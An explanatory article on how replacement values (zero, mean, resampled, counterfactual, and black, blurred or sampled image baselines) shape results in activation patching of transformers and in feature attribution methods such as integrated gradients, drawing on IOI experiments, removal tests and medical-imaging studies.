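# Ablation choices in activation patching and the baseline problem in feature attribution

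## What does it mean to remove part of an input or part of a network?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One common method is to remove something, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. In input attribution, the researcher removes part of the input, such as a patch of pixels or a word. In activation patching, the researcher intervenes on the output of an internal part of the network. In both cases, the network cannot run without something in place of the removed part, and the measured importance depends on what the researcher puts there.

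### Inside a transformer

Experiments on internal parts mostly use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019 and which is much smaller than current models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes its structure in detail.

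The forward pass first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the text. These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum with one vector for each token position. Twelve layers then work on the stream in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small network of the older kind), which processes each position on its own. Neither heads nor MLP layers overwrite the stream. They read its current value, compute a vector and add it:

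stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary.

A component is any internal part whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. Its activation is the vector it produces on a given input. Because the residual stream is a sum, later components receive the total rather than the separate contributions. Changing one head's output therefore affects every later component that reads from the stream.

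### Measuring the output

The scores at the end of a forward pass are called logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logit difference is the gap between two chosen tokens, usually the right answer and a plausible wrong one. A difference of 3.56 makes the first token about 35 times as probable as the second. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens; lower is better. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, such as the network's predictions before and after an intervention, and is zero only when they are identical.

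These measures can give different results for the same intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference the most, because components add to the residual stream and so their effects on the logit difference roughly add up. Effects on probability don't, since an extra 2 on a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But if the network starts out favouring the wrong answer, any damage that flattens its predictions towards uniform will shrink the logit difference and look like an improvement. KL divergence detects a departure in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

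### The slot that cannot stay empty

Whatever the measure, importance by removal is a subtraction:

importance of a part = output with the part intact − output with the part replaced

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, formalize this for internal components. They score the network by its average loss over many inputs, so they reverse the order of subtraction, taking the loss after removal minus the original loss. A large positive number therefore still marks an important component. The rest of the network keeps its weights and computes as usual from whatever inputs it now receives.

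The formula has "replaced" in it because a part cannot simply be deleted. An image classifier multiplies a fixed number of pixel values by a fixed table of weights, so it cannot process an image with missing pixels. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) base their account of 26 explanation methods on the fact that most models need all their features, so every method must adopt some convention for the missing ones. Language models accept texts of different lengths, so a researcher can cut a word out, but this moves every later word to a new position and leaves a different sentence.

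Inside the network, leaving a head's output out of the running sum is the same as adding zero, so Wang and colleagues treat deleting a component as replacing its output with zero. Downstream components compute with that zero as they would with any other value.

A component's measured importance can depend heavily on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose the activation is 10 on the present input and 9 on average, and the later layers double it. The component's importance, measured as the drop in output, is 20 if the activation is replaced with 0 and 2 if it is replaced with its average. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of the whole activation, and the second measures only the effect of its difference from the average on this input.

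The idea of removal narrows the choice of replacement value but does not settle it. Covert and colleagues require that the output after removal not depend on the removed feature's original value, and Li and Janson similarly require that a component's replacement carry no information about the current input. Zero, an average and a value from an unrelated input all meet these requirements.

Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues cover avoid the need for a replacement value by training a separate model without the feature. This takes computing time, but the main problem is that the comparison now involves two networks, and the second may have learned to find the same information elsewhere. That may be fine for deciding whether a feature is worth collecting. It is less useful for explaining a particular network, which is why Li and Janson insist that only the component's value may change.

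### Input attribution and activation patching

Input attribution scores each part of an input for its influence on the output. For images, the scores form a heatmap over the picture. The baseline is the input that represents absent features, such as a black image. Covert and colleagues describe each removal-based method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines (such as the predicted probability or the loss), and how it summarises the results as scores. The last choice matters because features interact. A method may remove each feature one at a time, or it may compute a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding the feature to every possible subset of the others. A researcher can combine any removal with any behaviour and any summary.

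Activation patching replaces an activation during a forward pass, usually with the activation from another input, and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
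3. In the patched run, it processes the altered prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, that component matters for the answer. The usual score is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires the denominator to be positive and not too small for this interpretation to hold. The ratio means little when the two prompts have nearly the same effect.

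Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the clean one and checking whether the model still gives its original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising (clean into corrupted) and noising (corrupted into clean), and warn that their results are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Noising corresponds to the subtraction above.

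The choice of second prompt determines which components activation patching can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that register the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Neither experiment will find a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model depends on it.

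Researchers use the word "ablation" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly reserve it for replacing activations with zeros or averages, while Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count patching as a kind of ablation. Ablation and patching differ mainly in purpose. Ablation replaces an activation to remove the component's contribution, whereas patching can also restore information or swap one piece of information for another.

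In the position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that input attribution and activation patching belong together. They compare three lines of research from separate communities: feature attribution (which parts of the input mattered), data attribution (which training examples mattered) and component attribution (which internal parts mattered). They argue that all three rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and differ mainly in what they apply them to.

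Perturbation measures the effect of removing something. A researcher can cover part of an image with a grey square to study features, patch an activation to study components, or study data by dropping a training example and retraining the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one number changes slightly, and it can be used to estimate the effect of a perturbation with less computation. Attribution patching, for example, multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, which avoids a separate run for every component. Linear approximation fits a simple additive model to the results of many removals and uses its coefficients as the scores.

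The techniques that take less compute generally still need a replacement value. Attribution patching uses the difference between that value and the original, and the additive models learn from removals that were made with some replacement value. A bare gradient needs no replacement, but it describes only very small changes, and Li and Janson object that it can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear network.

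Zhang and colleagues address several opposing views, including that the three fields have done well separately, with their own aims and points of comparison, and will continue to do so. They grant another objection, that the three techniques do not cover everything, since sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few active features, fit none of the categories neatly. The shared vocabulary also hides a difference in whether a replacement value is needed. A training set with one example fewer is still a training set, so data attribution can remove an example without replacing it, though the model must then be retrained. Removing a feature or component from a fixed network requires putting something in its place. The shared difficulties that Zhang and colleagues discuss are heavy computation, inconsistent results between runs and the lack of good evaluation; they do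 not include the choice of replacement.

### The indirect object identification task

Many comparisons of replacement values use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues introduced. Miller and colleagues described its circuit in 2024 as the most studied in any language model. An IOI prompt names two people, repeats one name and stops where the other should come. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the correct next word is "John". Wang and colleagues generated these prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each of these words is one token long, so that token positions line up across prompts. The repeated name can come first or second in the opening clause.

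Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the repeated one, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Different scoring probably explains the gap, since the correct name can have a higher logit than the repeated name but a lower one than some third word.

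Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they claim form a circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task. In outline, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, the repeated name) use this information to steer attention away from that name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

Researchers alter the names in several ways to obtain a second prompt. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, the main versions are these:

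| Version | Names in order | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary, John … Mary | John | |
| Repeated name swapped | Mary, John … John | Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Opening names reversed | John, Mary … Mary | John | The position of the answer only |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | The names only |
| Three unrelated names (ABC) | Gary, Nora … Naomi | None | The names, and the fact that one repeats |

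Zhang and Nanda use the swapped version, which is itself a proper IOI sentence with the opposite answer. Wang and colleagues designed the ABC version for averaging. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so a head's average output over these prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice. Using three unrelated names removes that information but keeps the grammar. Both versions remain in use. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) run the task with each in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, using GPT-2 and newer model families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

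In the original paper, the effect of a patch depended on the choice of prompt. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered prompts. Without a patch, the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the altered prompts used new names in the same pattern, to −0.99 when they reversed the opening names, and to −3.16 when they swapped the repeated name. In the last case, the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Wang and colleagues accounted for these figures as the sum of two signals in the heads' output, one for the position of the repeated name, contributing about 2.31 in either direction, and one for its identity, contributing about 0.99.

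## What did the choice of baseline do to input attributions?

Researchers in input attribution encountered the replacement problem mainly through integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017. The method requires a baseline and remains one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed how much an image classifier's heatmaps change with the baseline.

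Integrated gradients corrects a weakness of the plain gradient. A network may depend heavily on a feature and still have a gradient near zero, because its output has already levelled off. This is called saturation. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.2, and then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is 0, so a heatmap of gradients would leave the pixel blank. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

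IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the network's output for one class, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient is 5 over the first fifth of the line and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is 1, so the pixel's attribution is 1, which is the whole rise in output.

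In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, 500 of them in the experiments of Sturmfels and colleagues. They check that the sum is accurate enough with a property called completeness, under which the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose one. It requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so changing the baseline can change both this total and how it is divided among the input features.

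### A two-pixel example

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier gives it the score f = 2(1 − x₁) + x₂. The score rises as the first pixel darkens and as the second brightens, so the image (0, 1), a black pixel beside a white one, gets the highest possible score, 3. Because the function is linear, its gradient is −2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second everywhere, and each pixel's attribution is its gradient times its brightness minus the baseline brightness, (xᵢ − baselineᵢ).

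| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution to the dark pixel | Attribution to the bright pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The dark pixel accounts for 2 of the 3 points but gets no attribution under the black baseline. The first row correctly explains why this image scores higher than a black one, since a black image already has a dark first pixel. But a reader who takes the heatmap as a list of what the classifier relies on will wrongly conclude that the dark pixel doesn't matter.

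### Black, average, blurred and sampled baselines

The usual default is a black image, with every input value at zero, which is simple and contains no object. But the attribution formula includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero wherever the input is also black. Sturmfels and colleagues saw this in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the heatmap for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale. They also describe a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other measurements. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but it receives an attribution of zero with an all-zero baseline.

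Any single-colour baseline has the same blind spot for pixels of its own colour. The average colour of a dataset has it too, though it is closer to ordinary pixel values than black is. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier comparison in which mean baselines gave better attributions than zero baselines.

A maximum-distance baseline avoids the blind spot by moving every pixel as far from its real value as the brightness range allows. For the two-pixel image, this baseline is (1, 0), which scores 0 and gives seemingly ideal attributions of 2 and 1. But it is close to a photographic negative of the input, so it carries a lot of information about the image, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it no longer represents missing information.

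Blurring removes detail in a way that looks natural to people. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used blurred images in 2017 to stand for missing information, and Sturmfels and colleagues adopted them as a baseline. The weakness of this baseline is that it gives edges and fine texture more credit than smooth regions, whatever the classifier relies on. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so in a smooth region it hardly differs from the original pixel and the attribution is small.

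A random noise baseline isn't biased toward any one colour or toward edges. But a noise pixel can match the real pixel by chance, which leaves a gap in the heatmap. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, point out that noise also adds patterns of its own. The change in score between baseline and input may then partly reflect those patterns disappearing, so the heatmap can highlight things that are not in the picture, as they saw with a photograph of a starfish.

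Averaging over many baselines reduces both problems. Gabriel Erion and colleagues developed this into expected gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the training data. Instead of one reference image there is now a distribution of images, D:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, over x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Each sample uses a new baseline and a single random point on the line from it to the input, so the method does not need a full integral for every baseline. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. In the two-pixel example, if half the baselines are black and half are white, the average attributions are 1 and 0.5, the same as with the grey baseline. Averaging over baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline for any linear function, but the two can differ for a neural network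 because its gradient changes along the line.

Expected gradients also has problems. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, found that it often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, add that although each sampled image is realistic, the points between it and the input are not. For example, the midpoint between two patients' chest X-rays shows one chest superimposed on another. The researcher also still has to choose D, the distribution of baselines, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether the method has "simply postponed the problem".

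Xu and colleagues tried to do without the baseline. Their method, Blur IG, replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with a sequence of images that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens. Increasing Gaussian blur provably never creates a new light or dark spot, so the sequence cannot introduce patterns the way noise can. In one photograph that the classifier correctly recognised as a carton of eggnog, integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the carton, while Blur IG highlighted the label. The classifier called similar containers without a label "water jug", which suggests that Blur IG was right in this case. The method still has a baseline, the most blurred image, which is determined by the input and the maximum blur. The researcher must set that maximum high enough to leave no information in the image.

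### Which baseline scores best?

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) used 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18 to measure the effect of the baseline. It compared plain integrated gradients with two variants that take different routes from baseline to input. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral integrated gradients, the paper's own method, adds coarse structure before fine detail.

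| Method | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score, DiffID, is the area under the curve in an insertion test minus the area in a deletion test. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of attributed importance and plots the classifier's confidence as it goes. If the heatmap ranks the pixels that matter first, confidence falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area. If both tests fill missing pixels with the same values, a random ranking should score about zero, because both tests produce the same kinds of half-empty image.

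For plain integrated gradients, the score almost doubles when the baseline changes from black to blurred, with the same classifier. The baseline also changes how the methods compare. With a black baseline, the spectral method scores more than twice as high as integrated gradients. With a blurred one, its lead is about 3%, and with a mean baseline the guided method comes first. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is the least sensitive to the baseline, and the figures support this. But much of its advantage over plain integrated gradients in tests with a black baseline seems to come from how badly the plain method does there.

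DiffID results alone don't establish that blurred baselines are better than black ones, because DiffID depends on removing pixels and has to fill the gaps with something.

### Removal tests depend on the fill

The two-pixel classifier shows the consequence. The black-baseline heatmap ranks the bright pixel first, and the white-baseline heatmap ranks the dark pixel first. A deletion test follows each ranking and records the score before any removal, after one pixel and after both:

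| Order of removal | Scores when black fills the gaps | Scores when white fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel first (from the black baseline) | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Dark pixel first (from the white baseline) | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 1 |

A heatmap does better on this test if the model's score falls earlier as pixels are removed. Each heatmap does best when the test represents missing pixels the same way its baseline does, so the black-baseline heatmap wins with a black fill and the white-baseline heatmap wins with a white fill.

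*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind, that even for linear models the best attribution method depends on which of two common fills the test uses. When zeros replace the removed pixels, removing a pixel changes the output by its weight times its value. Methods whose scores equal that product, such as integrated gradients, then give the best possible rankings. When the test instead adds random noise to each pixel, the effect depends on the weight and the noise but not on the pixel's original value, so the plain gradient is optimal, as is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

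The same happens in real networks. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. They replaced the deleted pixels with noise, with single values such as zero or the mean, with shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, and with versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed sharply with the choice of replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

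Insertion tests looked more stable, giving much the same ranking under 11 different fills, but this does not reassure Picard and colleagues. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still far off-distribution, meaning unlike any of the network's ordinary inputs. The test therefore favours heatmaps that quickly restore something recognisable. In deletion tests, 80% of the score builds up while the image is still fairly normal, so it is doubtful that subtracting one score from the other, as DiffID does, cancels the distortion in both.

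They then measured how much information each fill removed by how far the network's logits fell. They measured how far off-distribution the fill pushed the image by the distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. No existing fill removed information efficiently while keeping images normal. The classifier also confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of fill, although these should have given it no reason to prefer any class.

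### What a network does with masked inputs

If a classifier's confidence drops when black squares cover part of a photograph, the squares may have hidden something important, or the classifier may handle pictures with black squares badly. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. Their remedy, remove and retrain, deletes the pixels ranked highest in a heatmap from every training image, trains a new network on the results and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, a loss of accuracy points more clearly to lost information. But it is a different network from the one the heatmap was meant to explain.

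Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal took the criticism further in 2021. According to Picard and colleagues' summary, they argued that a network's response to an off-distribution input depends on the model's built-in tendencies and its random starting weights. Training pushes a network towards the right answers on real inputs but does little to constrain its answers on masked ones. Two copies trained from different starting weights could give the same answers on every real photograph but different answers once half the pixels are removed. A heatmap built from the masked versions would then partly reflect the random starting weights, although its users expect it to show what the network learned from data. The same criticism applies to scores from removal tests. One remedy is to include masked inputs in the original training so that the network learns how to handle them.

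Masking can also shift a model's predictions in a consistent direction, which Saachi Jain and colleagues named missingness bias in 2022. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, masking moved predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. In an attribution method that works by masking, that shift would count as evidence about the covered patches.

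The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs)

If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. Masking can cause errors even when the bias is zero, because equal numbers of errors in both directions cancel out.

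Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes little compute and doesn't change the network. It multiplies the network's logits by a matrix and adds a vector, both fitted so that the adjusted output on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the complete input. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate. In tests on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the network or changing its architecture. Filling gaps with mean values had mixed effects, and built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse.

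These results suggest that much of the measured bias is a simple shift in the outputs, but it is still unclear what the corrected attributions mean. The correction pushes the output towards the original prediction even when the mask has covered the tumour, so it may also cancel some real loss of evidence. The heatmap then describes the corrected model rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues also note that the method needs access to logits and can overfit when there are many classes, as with a language model's vocabulary.

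### Medical images

Disease can show up in a medical image as a missing feature. A collapsed lung may appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary, and a recording of pressure in the oesophagus may lack the normal waves. A black image is therefore a poor baseline for representing the absence of disease. Geiger and colleagues argue that the baseline for such images should look like a plausible healthy scan and stay close to the patient's own. They used two kinds of generative model to produce a healthy version of each diseased image, which served as the baseline for integrated gradients. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the annotated diseased region, so lower is better.

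| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Training images (expected gradients) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy version | 0.72–0.75 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.60–0.61 |

Among the ordinary baselines, training images do best on the pressure recordings, blur on the X-rays and black on the brain scans, so blur's advantage on ImageNet evidently does not carry over to every kind of image. The two healthy versions do best on the pressure recordings and brain scans, and one of them does best on the X-rays.

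Part of that success follows from the formula. Wherever the healthy version equals the original, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, and so is the attribution. A generator that changes only diseased tissue will therefore confine the heatmap to diseased tissue. If the classifier also relied on a marker in the corner of the X-ray and the generator left it unchanged, the marker would get zero attribution. The pixels that automatically get zero are now those the generator leaves unchanged, rather than black pixels as with the black baseline. This may be acceptable when a doctor wants to know which visible abnormality raised the score, but it is risky for someone checking whether the classifier relies on features it shouldn't.

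Geiger and colleagues also tried removal tests but decided not to rely on them. They filled the removed pixels with the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the average of healthy training images. The results varied with the fill, and they found no clear criterion for choosing one. As a check, they took the black-baseline heatmap and erased everything outside the annotated region, so the map had no false attributions by construction. This map should have done well on the tests, but it did not consistently do so. Either the classifier was using information outside the region or the unnatural fill was causing the drop in confidence, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

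Judging heatmaps by their overlap with an annotated region avoids the choice of fill, but it does not test what the model uses. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that models with similar overlap can differ much more in how strongly they rely on the region. It compares two models that use ultrasound video to estimate the fraction of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The models' heatmaps overlapped the ventricle at 3.55 and 4.20 times the chance level, a difference of 18%. But replacing the ventricle changed the first model's estimate twice as much as replacing a control region of equal area, and the second model's six times as much.

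Han and Kim filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They avoided black because a black patch could itself act as a signal, but they did not compare the two fills. Even with the same fill, the number of frames in which the ventricle is replaced can reverse the conclusion. When they replaced it in all 32 frames of a clip, the first model's estimate moved 2.0 times as much as when they replaced the control region. When they replaced it only in the two frames that experts had annotated, the ratio was 0.95. The second ratio alone would suggest that the model ignores the ventricle, but the other 30 frames still showed it.

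### Points of agreement and dispute

Researchers now largely accept that a heatmap describes a difference from a reference. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They offer a checklist so that studies report the reference along with the heatmap. Reporting the reference lets readers interpret a result, but it does not tell researchers which reference to use.

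Recent proposals disagree on whether the baseline should depend on the image. Picard and colleagues want a baseline that depends on the network but not on the image, since one made from the image may reintroduce information. They search for a picture that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and report a better balance between removing information and keeping images normal. Geiger and colleagues want a baseline made for each image. Picard and colleagues need a fair test for comparing heatmaps, while Geiger and colleagues want to explain a diagnosis, so a baseline that suits one aim may not suit the other.

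Morasso and colleagues define a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the network's output favours neither class, and select a boundary point for each input. They tested the idea only on synthetic data. Many baselines can be neutral for the same input. Suppose the two-pixel classifier outputs "yes" above a score of 1.5. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) lies exactly on the boundary, and so do (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 1). The attributions sum to 1.5 with each baseline, but the dark and bright pixels receive 1 and 0.5 with the first, 0.5 and 1 with the second, and 1.5 and 0 with the third. Choosing among them requires a further criterion. Researchers also disagree about whether to draw replacements independently of the remaining features or make them fit those features.

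## What does each kind of ablation remove, and which baseline does it resemble?

The same disagreement exists over internal components, where some replacement values ignore the current input and others stay close to it. The options are easier to compare if one splits an activation into two parts. Write h(x) for a component's activation on the input x, and μ for its average over a reference distribution D, the set of inputs from which a researcher takes means or samples. Then

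h(x) = μ + v(x)

where the variation v(x) is the difference between this input's activation and the average one. The mean μ is the same for every input, so it holds no information about which input the network received. Later components may still depend on it, in the way that a formula depends on its constants.

### Five replacement values

| Replacement | Value used instead of h(x) | What that value contains |
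|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Neither the mean nor the variation |
| Mean | μ | The mean only |
| Resample | h(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | The mean and another input's variation |
| Gaussian noise | h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution | The mean, the original variation and noise |
| Counterfactual | h(x*), with x* a chosen partner of x | The mean and the partner's variation |

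In the earlier example, where the activation is 10, the mean is 9 and later layers double the activation, zero ablation lowered the output by 20 and mean ablation lowered it by 2. Resample ablation might insert 7, from an input whose activation is 2 below the mean, and lower the output by 6.

How much mean ablation removes depends on D. If D contains only Python code, a component that detects which programming language a text is in gives the same output throughout, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged. If D contains all sorts of text, the component's output on Python differs from its average, and mean ablation removes the difference. Zero ablation removes the whole output in both cases. A circuit that must work when everything outside it is zero-ablated therefore has to include every component the model needs to handle Python at all, even if the researcher only wants to know how the model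 matches brackets.

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, and in a transformer it amounts to deleting the component. Mean ablation replaces the component with a constant vector. Both are the right experiments for finding out what a network can do without. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use both to shrink models. In GPT-2 small, deleting a head removes 196,608 parameters, and their smallest task-specific models had up to 82.77% fewer parameters than the original.

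Researchers still use zero ablation on recent models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied heads that become active when a language model learns to reason at length before answering. Zeroing five to ten of these heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop is about one problem. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions in the same model reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks. But in a related model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the trivia heads raised the AIME score from 40% to 50%. The collapse to zero is hard to interpret, because the trivia heads may have supplied information that the smaller model used for mathematics, or later layers may have depended only on their constant output. Mean ablation of the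 same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation in their study of indirect object identification because they considered zero arbitrary and because later components may rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term (a constant offset). Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, add that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and may then act as a strong signal itself.

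Mean ablation removes the information in a component's output that varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. In the IOI task, a name mover head's average output no longer indicates which name to predict, but it still indicates that the next word is a name. The word at a given position may be a verb in one sentence template and a noun in another, so Wang and colleagues preserved grammatical information by averaging each head's output only over sentences from the same template.

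A statistical argument also supports the mean. Li and colleagues reason that if later layers can't receive a component's actual value, its average is the most general estimate of that value. In Li and Janson's more precise version, the mean is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the activation.

μ = the value of a that minimises the average of |h(x) − a|² over D

If the later layers are linear in the activation, with coefficients independent of it, replacing the activation with its mean also gives the smallest average squared error in the network's output. Most networks are far from linear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

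### Resampling and causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Lawrence Chan and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2022) makes the fullest case for resampling. It takes the claim that a component doesn't matter to mean that the network may depend on general properties of the component's activation, such as its usual size, but not on anything specific to the current input. The claim can't mean that the network never uses the activation, because replacing it with an enormous number would in practice wreck the model. Swapping in the activation from another random input tests the claim directly, because that activation has all the usual properties but no connection to the right answer.

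Causal scrubbing applies this test to a whole explanation of a network. The researcher writes down what each component supposedly computes, and a program makes every swap that should then be harmless. In one of Redwood Research's examples, the input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D reports whether at least one check succeeded. Component C plays no part. The hypothesis permits two sorts of swap:

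- The program may replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is above 3 in both.
- The program may replace C's activation with the one from any input at all.

The program works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps at once as it can. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change. Redwood Research expresses the result as the share of the loss recovered:

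loss recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − original loss)

The randomised loss is the model's loss after the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs, so that its outputs are unrelated to the answers. A perfect explanation scores 100%, though scores can go above 100% or below zero.

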